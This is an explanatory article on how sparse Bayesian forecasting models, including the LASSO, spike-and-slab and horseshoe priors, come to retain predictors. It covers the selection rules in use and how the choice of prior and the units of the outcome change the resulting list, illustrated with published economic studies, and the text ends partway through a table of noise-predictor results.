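# Interpreting the predictors that sparse Bayesian forecasting models retain

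## What shrinkage does to a forecast, and what "important" can mean

Forecasters in economics, finance and other fields often have far more candidate predictors than their data can support. A predictor is a variable whose value the forecaster knows when making the forecast and uses to make it. Sparse forecasting models, many of them Bayesian, handle the excess through shrinkage. They pull the estimated coefficients towards zero, most of them all or nearly all the way, which reduces estimation error. A few predictors keep coefficients clearly different from zero, and researchers commonly report these retained predictors as the variables that drive the outcome. Whether that claim is justified depends on how the predictors were selected and what the researchers mean by "drive".

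Kohns and Szendrei (2021), in *Decoupling Shrinkage and Selection for the Bayesian Quantile Regression*, forecast the growth of US gross domestic product (GDP) from 229 economic series. They use quantile regression, which predicts a chosen percentile of the possible outcomes instead of the average. For instance, growth has a one-in-twenty chance of falling below the 5th percentile. According to their abstract, policymakers can use the method to learn "which variables drive downside risk to the macro economy". When they introduce the application, they aim more modestly to understand "which variables drive the forecasting results".

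At the one-year horizon, interest rates and consumer sentiment feature more strongly in the model of the lower tail. A central banker who had read only the abstract might conclude that lower interest rates would make a slump less likely. But the finding is only that the forecasting equation puts weight on interest rates, and it could do so because rates tend to be high late in an expansion, whether or not they help end it.

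### The forecasting regression

The equation behind the claim is a linear regression of the outcome h periods ahead on today's predictors:

yₜ₊ₕ = xₜ′β + εₜ₊ₕ

Here y is the outcome, x the list of K predictors, β their coefficients, ε the part of the outcome that the predictors miss, and h the forecast horizon. With quarterly data and h = 4, the regression pairs growth in the first quarter of 1990 with the predictors from the first quarter of 1989. A direct forecast uses a separate regression for each h, as Kohns and Szendrei do for one to four quarters. Quantile regression also gives each quantile its own coefficients. The explanation below uses the simpler case of forecasting the average.

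Ordinary least squares sets β to the value that minimises the sum of squared errors in past data. This works badly or not at all when there are many predictors. Kohns and Szendrei estimate 229 coefficients, but they make their first forecasts from 50 quarters of data, and their whole sample, from 1970 to 2019, has only 200. With fewer quarters than coefficients, infinitely many values of β fit the past data equally well, and least squares gives no basis for choosing among them.

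Least-squares forecasts deteriorate well before the number of predictors K reaches the number of observations T. If the predictors are independent draws from a normal distribution and the noise has variance σ², the expected squared error of a least-squares forecast on new data is σ²(1 + K/(T − K − 1)). For T = 200, ten predictors add about 5% to the unavoidable error, 50 add about 34%, and 100 roughly double it. The increase is the same whether the true coefficients are large or all zero, because it comes from estimating them. Real economic series are neither independent nor normal, so these figures are only a guide, but the problem is general. Athey and Imbens (2019) note in *Machine Learning Methods Economists Should Know About* that with three or more predictors, some estimator that shrinks towards zero has a lower expected squared error than least squares.

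To see why, consider one coefficient with true value β, which least squares estimates without bias and with standard error s. If we multiply the estimate by a weight w between 0 and 1, its expected squared error is w²s² + (1 − w)²β². This is smallest at w = β²/(β² + s²), which is always below 1. If β equals s, the expected squared error is s² whether the forecaster keeps the full estimate or deletes the predictor, but only s²/2 if the forecaster halves the estimate. The coefficient that forecasts best is then, on average, half its true size. Because β is unknown, the forecaster needs a rule for how much to shrink each coefficient.

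The rules differ in how many coefficients they assume are non-zero. In a sparse model only a few predictors have non-zero coefficients, while in a dense model most do, though each coefficient may be small. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2017), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, treat selection and shrinkage as alternative ways to reduce excessive estimation error. Ridge regression, the standard dense method, penalises the squares of the coefficients, which shrinks them all but removes none. It can forecast very well, but it doesn't produce a short list of predictors to report. Researchers disagree about how often economic data are sparse.

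### The LASSO, the spike-and-slab prior and the horseshoe prior

The LASSO (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator), which Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, adds a penalty to the least-squares criterion. It minimises

Σₜ (yₜ₊ₕ − xₜ′β)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Forecasters often choose λ by trying several values and seeing which predicts best on data held back from the fit. When the predictors are uncorrelated and have unit variance, the solution is simple: the LASSO moves every least-squares estimate towards zero by the same amount, λ/(2T), and sets to exactly zero any estimate smaller than that. Small coefficients disappear. Large ones stay in, but, as Bhadra, Datta and colleagues (2017), in *Lasso Meets Horseshoe*, point out, they keep a bias that does not fade as they grow.

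The LASSO also has a Bayesian interpretation. A Bayesian analysis combines a prior, which is a probability distribution for the coefficients before seeing the data, with the data to give a posterior, the distribution afterwards. If each coefficient has a Laplace prior, with density proportional to exp(−a|βⱼ|), then minus the logarithm of the posterior is, apart from a constant, the sum of squared errors divided by 2σ², plus a Σⱼ|βⱼ|. Multiplying by 2σ² gives the LASSO criterion with λ = 2σ²a, so the LASSO estimate is the mode of this posterior, its highest point. Because the Laplace density has a sharp corner at zero, coefficients can be exactly zero at the mode.

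The rest of the posterior is not sparse. A continuous prior gives no probability to a coefficient of exactly zero, so neither does the posterior, and every draw from it has all K coefficients non-zero. *Bayesian linear regression with sparse priors* (Castillo, Schmidt-Hieber and van der Vaart, 2015) calls the full posterior "a useless object" because the prior's strength, a, must be very large to shrink the irrelevant coefficients close to zero, and at that strength the prior cannot separate the coefficients that are truly small from those that are not. A study that reports results from a "Bayesian LASSO" normally uses this full posterior, so none of its coefficients are zero unless the researchers apply a further rule to set some to zero.

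A spike-and-slab prior builds the zeros in. In the version that Giannone and colleagues use,

βⱼ = 0 with probability 1 − q, and βⱼ ~ N(0, σ²γ²) with probability q.

The lump of probability at zero is the spike, and the wide normal distribution is the slab. The parameter q governs how many predictors enter, and γ² governs how much the model shrinks those that do. Giannone and colleagues estimate both, so the fitted model can turn out sparse or dense. For each predictor, the posterior gives an inclusion probability, which is the probability that its coefficient is non-zero given the data. Giannone and colleagues use nearly the same name for q, but q is a single number for all the predictors. A small coefficient gets a low inclusion probability and a posterior average close to zero, while a large one gets an inclusion probability near 1 and is shrunk only mildly. Some versions replace the lump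 with a very narrow distribution, so that coefficients in the spike are almost zero instead of exactly zero. Kohns and Szendrei, for example, use a normal distribution with one hundred-thousandth of the slab's variance.

The horseshoe prior, from a 2010 paper by Carvalho, Polson and Scott, has no lump at zero:

βⱼ ~ N(0, λⱼ²τ²), with λⱼ ~ C⁺(0,1) and τ ~ C⁺(0,1).

C⁺(0,1) is the half-Cauchy distribution, which covers only positive numbers and has density 2/(π(1 + x²)). Much of its probability lies near zero, but its tail is heavy enough that very large values remain plausible. All the coefficients share the global scale τ, and each has its own local scale λⱼ (unrelated to the LASSO's λ). *Horseshoe Regularization for Machine Learning in Complex and Deep Models* (2019) explains that τ is typically small, which shrinks every coefficient, while the heavy tails of the λⱼ allow a few to stay large.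 With uncorrelated predictors, the posterior mean of a coefficient is its least-squares estimate times one minus an average shrinkage factor, which lies between 0 and 1. The prior on the shrinkage factor is concentrated near 0, where a coefficient is barely shrunk, and near 1, where it is shrunk almost to zero but never exactly to zero. The horseshoe is named after the U shape of this prior.

This example compares the three methods on uncorrelated predictors with unit variance, where every least-squares estimate has a standard error of 0.1. The LASSO subtracts 0.15, the spike-and-slab prior has q = 0.5 and a slab with standard deviation 0.5, and the horseshoe's τ is fixed at 0.01.

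| Least-squares estimate | LASSO estimate | Spike-and-slab posterior mean | Inclusion probability | Horseshoe posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.02 | 24% | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.48 | over 99.9% | 0.45 |
| 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.96 | over 99.9% | 0.98 |

All three methods shrink the smallest estimate, which is only one standard error from zero, to zero or nearly zero, and only the LASSO also shrinks the largest substantially. This does not show that the true coefficient in the first row is zero. Giannone and colleagues illustrate the danger with 200 simulated observations in which all 100 predictors had non-zero coefficients. The LASSO retained far too few predictors because it set many small coefficients to zero, even though the predictors it dropped carried useful information together. A predictor's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that it is irrelevant.

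### Four meanings of "important"

Presence on the list is harder to interpret, because people use "important" in at least four senses:

1. The predictor correlates with the outcome h periods later.
2. It is useful given the other predictors: in a regression on all of them, with unlimited data, its coefficient would not be zero.
3. The forecast needs it: if the forecaster drops it and refits the model, errors on new data grow.
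4. It is a structural driver: if someone changed it, the outcome would change.

An invented example shows how they differ. Suppose that banks' willingness to lend, which no one can observe directly, raises growth in the following quarter. Willingness has variance 1, and growth equals willingness plus noise of variance 1. Two independent surveys of bank managers each measure willingness with a small error of variance 0.1. A newspaper also publishes an index, which is the first survey's result plus extra noise of variance 0.9.

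The newspaper index has a correlation of 0.5 with next quarter's growth, but its coefficient is exactly zero once the surveys are in the regression, because it contains nothing about lending that the first survey lacks. Each survey is useful given everything else, with a coefficient of about 0.48. Yet dropping the second survey raises the variance of the forecast error only from 1.05 to 1.09, because the first contains most of the same information. If the forecaster loses both surveys and has to rely on the newspaper index, the variance rises to 1.5. Neither survey causes growth. If a government persuaded bank managers to give more optimistic answers, the forecast would get worse and growth would not change. The structural driver, willingness to lend, is not in the dataset, so no selection method could have selected it.

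Statisticians developed shrinkage to make estimates and forecasts accurate as a whole, which does not require selecting the right variables. Athey and Imbens note that an analyst whose goal is predictive power is not trying to estimate a structural or causal parameter, and that researchers often over-interpret the variables the LASSO selects. Giannone and colleagues think structural readings of such models are unwarranted in most cases, because the models are predictive. Fava and Lopes (2020), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, object that much of economics is about the effects of particular variables, not prediction, and they value sparse models because these make partial effects easy to interpret. The need they describe is real, but being easy to read does not make a coefficient a reliable estimate of an effect. Shrinkage deliberately biases the coefficients, which may also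 include part of the effects of the variables left out.

Each sense of "important" beyond simple correlation therefore requires its own evidence. To say that a predictor is useful given the others, a researcher has to show that the model retains it regardless of the prior, the units or the presence of a near-substitute. To say that it is necessary for the forecast, the researcher has to compare forecasts with and without it on data not used to fit the model. Calling it a driver requires a reason to believe that changing it would change the outcome, and forecast accuracy alone does not provide one.

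Kohns and Szendrei measure forecast accuracy with a score that gives most weight to the lower tail, and lower scores are better. One year ahead, the horseshoe model with all 229 predictors scores 0.773. After a second step that sets small coefficients to zero, it scores 0.761, against 0.844 for a benchmark that uses only past GDP growth and an index of financial conditions, though they do not mark the gain over the benchmark as statistically significant. This fairly supports the modest claim, since a much shorter equation forecasts the lower tail about as well as the full one. But the second step removes many predictors at once, so we cannot tell from the scores whether the forecast needs interest rates in particular. The scores also do not measure how the risk of a slump would change if a central bank changed interest rates.

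## How a posterior is turned into a list of retained predictors

The horseshoe model that Kohns and Szendrei fitted keeps all 229 predictors because no coefficient in a horseshoe posterior is exactly zero. Ray and Bhattacharya (2018) explain in *Signal Adaptive Variable Selector for the Horseshoe Prior* that priors of this kind deliberately shrink coefficients instead of selecting predictors, partly because some predictors may have small but real effects.

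A spike-and-slab posterior contains exact zeros, but it gives each predictor a probability of being in the model, not a yes or no. *Projective Inference in High-dimensional Problems* (Piironen, Paasiniemi and Vehtari, 2018) points out that selection can remain difficult even after a successful fit with either prior, and that researchers often overlook this. The list of retained predictors therefore also depends on a rule that the analyst chooses. Analysts use the common rules to answer different questions, and these rules can produce different lists from the same posterior.

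### The shrinkage factor

The shrinkage factor, κ, is the share of a coefficient's least-squares estimate that the prior removes. For uncorrelated predictors under the horseshoe it is

κⱼ = s² / (s² + λⱼ²τ²)

where s is the standard error of the least-squares estimate, λⱼ the predictor's local scale and τ the global scale. Carvalho, Polson and Scott, who introduced the horseshoe, proposed a cut on this quantity. The usual version retains a predictor if the posterior average of κⱼ is below 0.5. An analyst who uses it is asking whether the estimate owes more to the data than to the prior.

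In the earlier example, with s = 0.1 and τ = 0.01, κ averages about 0.93 for the estimate of 0.1 and about 0.1 for the estimate of 0.5, so the rule drops the first predictor and keeps the second. The average reaches the rule's cutoff of 0.5 at an estimate of about 0.33, more than three standard errors from zero. With τ = 0.1, it reaches the cutoff at about 0.18. With τ = 1, κ averages only 0.33 even for an estimate of exactly zero, so the rule keeps every predictor. Ray and Bhattacharya write that the choice of threshold "remains an issue in practice".

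Follett and Yu (2017), in *Achieving Parsimony in Bayesian VARs with the Horseshoe Prior*, use κ without a fixed cutoff. They plot its whole posterior distribution for each coefficient and treat a series as important if the distribution is concentrated near 0. Their model is a vector autoregression (VAR), in which past values of every series help to forecast each one. They define κ as 1/(1 + λⱼ²), which leaves out τ and the standard error, so it measures how much the model shrinks one coefficient compared with the others in its equation.

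For the equation that forecasts the US money stock M1, they compared these plots with inclusion probabilities from a spike-and-slab prior on the same data, 1960 to 1999. The results agreed for almost all of the 32 coefficients. But the horseshoe left unemployment four quarters earlier unshrunk, while the spike-and-slab model excluded it with probability 0.999. The horseshoe also shrank M1's own value two quarters earlier, which the spike-and-slab model always included. Both models retained unemployment two quarters earlier, so unemployment helps to forecast the money stock in both, but its value a year earlier adds to the forecast only in the horseshoe model.

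### Credible intervals and inclusion probabilities

Many researchers retain a predictor when its 95% credible interval, the range that holds the coefficient with 95% posterior probability, excludes zero. This rule tests whether they can be confident of the coefficient's sign, given the prior and the other predictors, but it has little to do with the coefficient's size. With enough data, the interval can exclude zero for a coefficient too small to affect any forecast, and with few data it can include zero for one that improves forecasts. When predictors are similar, all their intervals may include zero even though the group clearly matters, as Piironen and colleagues show in a simulation.

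With a spike-and-slab prior, the usual cutoff for retaining a predictor is an inclusion probability of 0.5. Formally, a predictor's inclusion probability is the sum of the posterior probabilities of all the models that contain it (Mai, Quiroz and Tran, 2026, *Bayesian variable selection via collapsed importance-weighted variational inference over discrete model spaces*).

Barbieri and Berger (2004) argue for a threshold of 0.5 in *Optimal predictive model selection* and call the resulting set the median probability model. Suppose the posterior gives 40% to a model with only interest rates, 30% to one with only consumer sentiment, and 30% to one with both. Interest rates then have an inclusion probability of 70% and sentiment 60%, so the median probability model contains both, although the most probable single model contains only interest rates.

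Barbieri and Berger asked which model has the smallest expected squared error when a forecaster has to pick one and use it repeatedly. They had hoped to find conditions under which the most probable model was best, and were surprised that the results they could prove were for the median probability model. These results hold under conditions they describe as "fairly severe". The basic result assumes that the predictors are uncorrelated and that a coefficient has the same posterior mean in every model that contains it. They also say that a forecaster who is free to average over all the models should do that instead.

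The 0.5 cut is therefore a rule for choosing a forecasting equation under squared error, not a standard of evidence. A predictor with an inclusion probability of 0.51 is almost as likely to be out of the model as in it. The estimated probabilities are also uncertain, because 229 candidates give about 10⁶⁹ possible models and any algorithm visits only a tiny fraction of them. An estimate near 0.5 can therefore fall on either side of the cut by chance.

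### Decoupling shrinkage and selection

Hahn and Carvalho (2014), in *Decoupling shrinkage and selection in Bayesian linear models*, treat the list as a summary that the researcher makes after the analysis, whatever the prior. Their method has four steps:

1. Fit the model with all the predictors and compute the posterior mean of the coefficients, β̄.
2. Look for a sparser set of coefficients, γ, that nearly reproduces the full model's fitted values. Formally, minimise (1/T) Σₜ (xₜ′β̄ − xₜ′γ)² + c × (number of non-zero coefficients in γ), where c is a charge for each retained predictor.
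3. Raise c from zero, so that the list shrinks from all the predictors to none.
4. For each list, use the posterior draws to compute a 90% interval for the share of the outcome's variance that the shorter equation would explain. Report the shortest list whose interval contains the share expected from the full model.

An exact search is impractical with even about 30 predictors, so Hahn and Carvalho replace the count in step 2 with a LASSO-type penalty that is weaker for large coefficients. The observed outcomes enter only through β̄. The goal is to find the fewest predictors that can match the full model's predictions to within the posterior uncertainty. Unlike applying a cutoff to each coefficient separately, this method accounts for correlation among the predictors.

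Hahn and Carvalho acknowledge that the 90% level is a convention. A less certain posterior gives wider intervals, so a short equation passes more easily. A short list can therefore reflect a short sample rather than an outcome that depends on few variables.

Their analysis of US crime data, with 47 observations and 15 predictors, shows how much the rules can differ. Under one spike-and-slab prior, the most probable model contained all 15 predictors, the median probability model contained 11, and decoupling retained 7. The four predictors that the median probability model retained and decoupling dropped had inclusion probabilities of 0.51 or 0.52. When refitted by least squares, the 7 predictors explained 82.6% of the variance in the sample and the 11 explained 85.4%. Decoupling retained the same 7 under all three priors that Hahn and Carvalho tried, which is encouraging, but the evidence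 comes from only one small dataset.

### The signal adaptive variable selector

Ray and Bhattacharya's signal adaptive variable selector (SAVS) is a fast approximation to decoupling, and it is the method that Kohns and Szendrei adapted for their second step. It gives each predictor its own penalty, equal to one over the square of its posterior mean coefficient, and takes a single step of the usual optimisation algorithm. The result is a formula that needs no further fitting. If β̂ⱼ is the posterior mean and Sⱼ the predictor's sum of squares over the sample, then

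new coefficient = β̂ⱼ × (1 − 1/(|β̂ⱼ|³Sⱼ)) if |β̂ⱼ|³Sⱼ > 1, and 0 otherwise.

A predictor with mean zero and unit variance has a sum of squares of about T, the number of observations. The rule then keeps coefficients whose absolute value exceeds 1/∛T, which is 0.17 for 200 observations and 0.115 for 660.

| Posterior mean | Cube × sum of squares, T = 200 | New coefficient, T = 200 | Cube × sum of squares, T = 660 | New coefficient, T = 660 |
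|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.66 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.68 | 0 | 2.23 | 0.08 |
| 0.20 | 1.60 | 0.08 | 5.28 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 25.0 | 0.48 | 82.5 | 0.49 |

A coefficient of 0.15 is left off the list with 200 observations but included with 660, because the cutoff falls as the sample grows. Larger samples justify a lower cutoff, but this one falls more slowly than the standard errors. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the cutoff is 2.4 least-squares standard errors at T = 200 and 3.0 at T = 660.

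Like decoupling, SAVS is used to find which coefficients could be zero without changing the fitted values much. But SAVS treats each predictor separately, and the size of its penalty is not based on a stated tolerance for forecast error. Ray and Bhattacharya tried basing the penalty on several powers of the coefficient and found that the square was "a reasonable default choice".

Because the cut is a fixed number, the list depends on the units of the outcome. Suppose a predictor with unit variance has a coefficient of 0.3 in a model of GDP growth measured in percent, so that a one-standard-deviation rise goes with 0.3 percentage points more growth. With 200 observations, 0.3³ × 200 = 5.4, and SAVS keeps the predictor. If growth is recorded as a fraction (0.02 instead of 2%), every coefficient is divided by 100 and the forecasts stay the same, because Ray and Bhattacharya scale the horseshoe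 prior by the noise. But 0.003³ × 200 is about 0.000005, so SAVS drops the predictor. SAVS would keep it only if a one-standard-deviation rise went with about 17 percentage points more growth. If growth were recorded in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), SAVS would keep nearly every predictor.

These lists differ even though the economy is the same. A researcher can avoid the problem by giving the outcome unit variance, as Hahn and Carvalho do before applying their own method. A reader of a SAVS list needs to know whether the researcher did this. Rescaling a predictor also changes where it falls relative to the cut.

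Ray and Bhattacharya tested SAVS against four other methods in 90 simulated settings with 1,000 datasets each. SAVS came first or second in 86 settings on a measure that combines both kinds of selection error. With 200 observations and ten true predictors among 500 uncorrelated candidates, it selected exactly the right set in 64% of the datasets. But the smallest true coefficient in any setting was 0.75, more than three times the cut even with 100 observations. The results are therefore little guide to how SAVS handles coefficients near the cut, which are the ones that make a list unstable.

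Results on real data were less reassuring. Ray and Bhattacharya used 22,575 gene-expression measurements from 60 mice to predict three outcomes, mainly to show that SAVS can handle so many predictors. Across the three outcomes, SAVS selected five genes and a competing Bayesian method selected six, with only one in common. The competing method also used a different prior, so the selection rule alone does not explain the disagreement.

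SAVS either keeps or drops each predictor, with no measure of uncertainty. Huber, Koop and Onorante (2019), in *Inducing Sparsity and Shrinkage in Time-Varying Parameter Models*, add such a measure by applying SAVS to every posterior draw instead of the posterior mean. They use the term "posterior inclusion probability" for the share of draws in which a coefficient is kept, and Kohns and Szendrei interpret their own shares in a similar way. The share is the probability that a coefficient is large enough in magnitude to survive the SAVS cut. The term is misleading for a horseshoe model because the posterior probability that a coefficient is non-zero is always 1 in such a model.

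The difference can be large. For example, if a coefficient's posterior is normal with mean 0.20 and standard deviation 0.05 in a sample of 200, its 95% interval runs from 0.10 to 0.30. The coefficient is almost certainly positive, yet SAVS retains it in only about 72% of draws. Changing the units of the outcome could move that share anywhere from 0 to 100%.

Kohns and Szendrei also changed the penalty. In simulations where many coefficients were non-zero, they found that the standard version usually needed more than ten steps to settle, so stopping after one could give a poor penalty. They choose the power of the coefficient from the data, using a criterion that weighs fit against the number of retained predictors. With 200 observations and unit-variance predictors, the cut is 0.07 for a power of 1, 0.17 for a power of 2 and 0.27 for a power of 3.

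They choose the power separately for each quantile, so the cutoff for the lower tail of GDP growth can differ from the cutoff for the middle. A predictor with the same coefficient at both quantiles could then appear on one list and not the other. This may affect their finding that interest rates and consumer sentiment feature more strongly in the lower tail. A reader would have to compare the coefficients before SAVS, rather than the selection shares, to tell whether the relationship itself is stronger there.

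### Projection onto smaller models

Piironen and colleagues also begin with a reference model that forecasts well using all the predictors. They then fit a smaller set of predictors to the reference model's predictions instead of to the observed outcomes. In a linear model, they compute the reference model's fitted values for each posterior draw and regress them on the smaller set by least squares. They repeat this for sets of increasing size and use cross-validation, which scores each set on observations left out of the fit, to see how much less accurate each set is than the reference model. The list is the smallest set whose loss of accuracy the researcher will accept.

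The reference model's predictions are much less noisy than the outcomes, which makes useful predictors easier to identify. Projection also re-estimates the coefficients, so a retained predictor's coefficient can change to compensate for the predictors left out. In the invented example of bank lending, projecting onto the first survey alone raises its coefficient from 0.48 to 0.91, and the forecast gets only slightly worse. Most researchers would accept that loss and report only the first survey.

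That list would correctly answer the question that projection addresses. Piironen and colleagues distinguish between finding a minimal set of predictors that forecasts well and finding every predictor related to the outcome, and they design their method for the minimal set. The second survey's absence from the list means only that the forecaster can do without it, and the survey may still contain information about growth.

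### A common cut of 0.5 under four priors

κ and the inclusion probability both lie between 0 and 1, so an analyst could apply the same cut to each. In *Continuous-Time Bayesian Networks with Structured Shrinkage Priors for Modelling Multimorbidity Trajectories*, Olaniran, Paria and colleagues (2026) tested this on simulated health records. They generated 100 datasets, each with 5,000 patients followed for five years. The rate at which a patient developed each of ten long-term conditions, such as diabetes, depended on the other conditions the patient already had, pairs of those conditions, age, sex and smoking. They based the true coefficients on a spike-and-slab analysis of real records from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and set about 60% of the coefficients for pairs to zero.

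They fitted the data with a spike-and-slab prior and three continuous priors: a regularised horseshoe (which also limits the largest coefficients), a Bayesian LASSO, and a normal prior with an estimated variance. For spike-and-slab, they retained coefficients with an inclusion probability above 0.5. For the other three, they retained coefficients whose posterior mean of 1 − κ was above 0.5.

The continuous priors retained nearly all coefficients, including close to 100% of those whose true value was zero. When the fitted model had the right form, the spike-and-slab prior retained about 72% of the non-zero coefficients for pairs of conditions and about 4% of the zero ones. All four priors gave almost identical forecasts for patients left out of the fit, with average log-likelihoods between −0.5731 and −0.5726.

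The formula for κ may explain why the cut failed. In this study κ is 1/(1 + Iv), where v is the coefficient's prior variance and I is the information about the coefficient in the data, roughly one over its squared standard error. So κ is below 0.5 whenever the prior standard deviation exceeds the standard error. If these are 0.1 and 0.05, κ is 0.2, even if the estimate is exactly zero. With thousands of patients, the standard errors are small, so almost any coefficient can pass the cut.

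A method can rank coefficients well even if its cutoff is badly placed, so Olaniran and colleagues also measured how often a randomly chosen non-zero coefficient scored higher than a randomly chosen zero one. Guessing would give 50%. The figure was 68–71% for the continuous priors and about 85–95% for spike-and-slab. This is unsurprising for the normal prior and the Bayesian LASSO. In both, v is the same for all coefficients of one type in an equation, so the score depends on how much data there is about each coefficient, not on its size. The horseshoe gives each coefficient its own local scale, so its κ can respond to size, but it did no better.

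This is evidence against ranking predictors by κ in data of this kind, but not against every ranking from a horseshoe model. The comparison did not test SAVS, projection, or ranking coefficients by posterior mean relative to uncertainty. When the model had the right form, the horseshoe's coefficient errors were only modestly larger than spike-and-slab's, so ranking by estimated size might well have done better than ranking by κ. The simulation also favoured spike-and-slab somewhat, because many true coefficients were exactly zero and the rest came from a spike-and-slab fit.

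Follett and Yu obtained a much better result with their version of κ, which leaves out the global scale and the standard error. They simulated a VAR with 200 observations and 256 coefficients, about half of them zero. For roughly 90% of the zero coefficients, the most probable value of κ was above 0.9. Removing predictors whose most probable κ was above 0.5 would therefore have eliminated most of the irrelevant ones, whereas the same cutoff eliminated almost none with the version that Olaniran and colleagues used. A rule such as "κ below 0.5" is incomplete unless the paper also gives the formula for κ and the global scale.

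## How the choice of prior changes the list

The global scale is one of several settings that an analyst chooses before seeing the data. Changing these settings can change the list of retained predictors even when the data and the selection rule stay the same. Economists have argued about how much this matters since Giannone and colleagues reported finding no clear support for a small set of predictors in most of the economic datasets they studied. With such data, the list can still be short and clear because the prior favors models with few predictors.

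### Separate priors for inclusion and shrinkage

Giannone and colleagues wanted to learn from the data whether a sparse or a dense model predicts better, so their spike-and-slab prior has one parameter for inclusion, q, and another for shrinkage, γ². Without shrinkage, a model can avoid overfitting only by dropping predictors, so it will look sparse almost regardless of the data.

They gave q a uniform prior, which treats small and large models alike. Few people have an opinion about γ², so they put a second uniform prior on R², roughly the share of the outcome's variance that the predictors explain. With K predictors of unit variance,

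R² = qKγ² / (qKγ² + 1).

For a given R², doubling q halves γ², so models with more predictors have smaller coefficients. This trade-off was even stronger in the posterior than in the prior.

They applied the model to six datasets that other economists had already used for prediction.

| Outcome | Candidate predictors | Observations | Posterior for q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly growth of US industrial production | 130 | 659 months | Peaks near 0.23 |
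| Economic growth of countries, 1960–85 | 60 | 90 countries | Favours including all |
| US equity premium (return on shares minus return on Treasury bills) | 16 | 68 years | Peaks at 1, but almost flat |
| Monthly returns on US shares | 144 | About 1.4 million | Peaks between 0 and 1 |
| US murder rates | 284 | 576 (48 states, 12 years) | Concentrated near 0 |
| US court rulings on government takings of property | 138 | 312 (12 circuits, 26 years) | Favours including all |

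For industrial production, a q of 0.23 corresponds to about 30 of the 130 predictors, but no predictor was consistently excluded. The inclusion probabilities therefore do not split into 30 high values and 100 near zero. In a summary for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Giannone and colleagues explain that many different models with about a quarter of the predictors forecast almost equally well. Collinearity probably contributes, because many of the series carry similar information.

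Only the crime data showed a clear pattern. The model always included the abortion rate, whose effect the original study set out to measure, and chose among 284 control variables. Even the most frequently included control, the square of income, had a posterior inclusion probability of only 65%. Another had a probability of about 10%, and the model rarely included the rest.

### Why expecting few predictors makes the list clearer

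Giannone and colleagues also mapped the inclusion probability of every predictor for each value of q. The maps showed no clear pattern near the values of q that the data favoured, except in the crime data. At very low values, more predictors dropped out and a few stood out. When they re-estimated the model with q forced to be very small, clearer patterns appeared in all six datasets. A researcher who was certain in advance that few predictors matter would therefore find a short list in any of these datasets.

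A simplified calculation shows how this happens. Suppose the predictors are uncorrelated and have unit variance, and let z be a predictor's least-squares estimate divided by its standard error. With T observations, the odds that the predictor belongs in the model are

q/(1 − q) × (1 + Tγ²)^(−1/2) × exp[(z²/2) × Tγ²/(1 + Tγ²)].

The first term is the prior odds. The second is a penalty for adding a coefficient that could have been large, and it grows with the width of the slab. The third increases as the estimate moves away from zero. The table applies the formula to a dataset the size of the industrial production data (T = 659, K = 130), assuming R² is 0.25.

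| Estimate, in standard errors | Inclusion probability, q = 0.02 | q = 0.23 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 9% | 84% |
| 1 | 0.4% | 14% | 88% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 38% | 95% |
| 3 | 16% | 84% | 99% |
| 4 | 86% | 99% | 99.9% |

When q is 0.02, a cutoff of 0.5 retains only the predictor in the last row. When q is 0.23, it retains the last two, and when q is 0.9, it retains every predictor, including one whose estimate is exactly zero. The estimates are the same in all three columns. Low values of q also create the sharpest contrast between neighbouring rows, which makes the list look decisive.

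When an analyst estimates q, the data help determine its value, so the analyst is not free to pick a column. But many published methods fix the expected number of predictors or assume it is small. Giannone and colleagues point out that the theory behind sparse selection typically rules out large models in advance, because otherwise there would be no guarantee of finding the right predictors.

### Averaged forecasts and single sparse models

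If one short list captured most of the useful information, a model with only those predictors should forecast well. Giannone and colleagues tested this on data they had not used to fit the models. For industrial production, they fitted the models to data from the 1960s, forecast the months of 1970, then added a year of data and repeated the exercise, for 45 rounds in all. For countries' economic growth, they fitted the models to a random half of the countries and predicted growth in the other half, and they did this 100 times.

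Their main forecast averaged over all the models, weighting each by its posterior probability. Restricting the average to models with at most five or ten predictors generally made the forecasts worse, except in the crime data. Using only the most probable model of that size usually made them worse still. Single models chosen by the LASSO and several other selection methods beat the full average in only a few cases, and only slightly.

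This is strong evidence against relying on one short list, but weaker evidence that most predictors matter. An average over many small models gives some weight to many predictors, even if the true model has only three. The better evidence for larger models is that averages limited to five or ten predictors lost accuracy, though this could happen even with few separate causes. In the bank lending example, both surveys have non-zero coefficients because each measures the same unobserved cause with error. A forecaster with 30 such surveys would want to use them all.

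With hindsight, some single models would have done better than the average. The average's mean squared error was 25% higher than that of the best single model for industrial production, and 45% higher for the court rulings. But Giannone and colleagues found these models by searching for the best results on the test data, which no forecaster could have done in advance, and they warn that the gap partly reflects overfitting.

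### Noise predictors and heavier tails

Fava and Lopes re-estimated the model on five of the six datasets, leaving out the share returns, and argued that the prior pushes the results towards dense models. They first examined the size of each coefficient when the model includes its predictor, which Giannone and colleagues had not reported. In the equity premium data, two predictors had inclusion probabilities of 46% and 44%, although their coefficients were tightly concentrated around zero and almost equally likely to be positive or negative.

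Including a predictor with a coefficient near zero barely changes the fit, so the data can hardly distinguish between including it and leaving it out. Fava and Lopes conclude that the model probably overstates how many predictors are needed. They used the coefficients to divide the 16 predictors into more and less important ones. The lowest inclusion probability among the more important predictors was 58%, and the highest among the less important ones was 51%. An economist who saw only the inclusion probabilities would miss most of the difference between the two groups.

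The odds formula gives similar numbers. With 68 observations, 16 predictors, q = 0.5 and R² = 0.1, the inclusion probability is 42% if the estimate is exactly zero, 48% if it is one standard error from zero, and 65% if it is two. An inclusion probability of 45% in such a small dataset therefore means that the data have barely changed the prior probability of 50%, not that they moderately support the predictor.

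Fava and Lopes then drew two predictors at random from a normal distribution and added them to each dataset. These predictors contain no information about the outcome, so a model that selects well should exclude them.

| Dataset | Observations | Inclusion probability, first noise predictor | Second noise predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder rates | 576 | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Industrial production | 659 | 12.2% | 21.1% |
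| Court rulings | 312 | 20.0% | 18.7% |
| Growth of countries | 90 | 56.1% | 55.2% |
| Equity premium | 68 | 71.0% | 48.4% |

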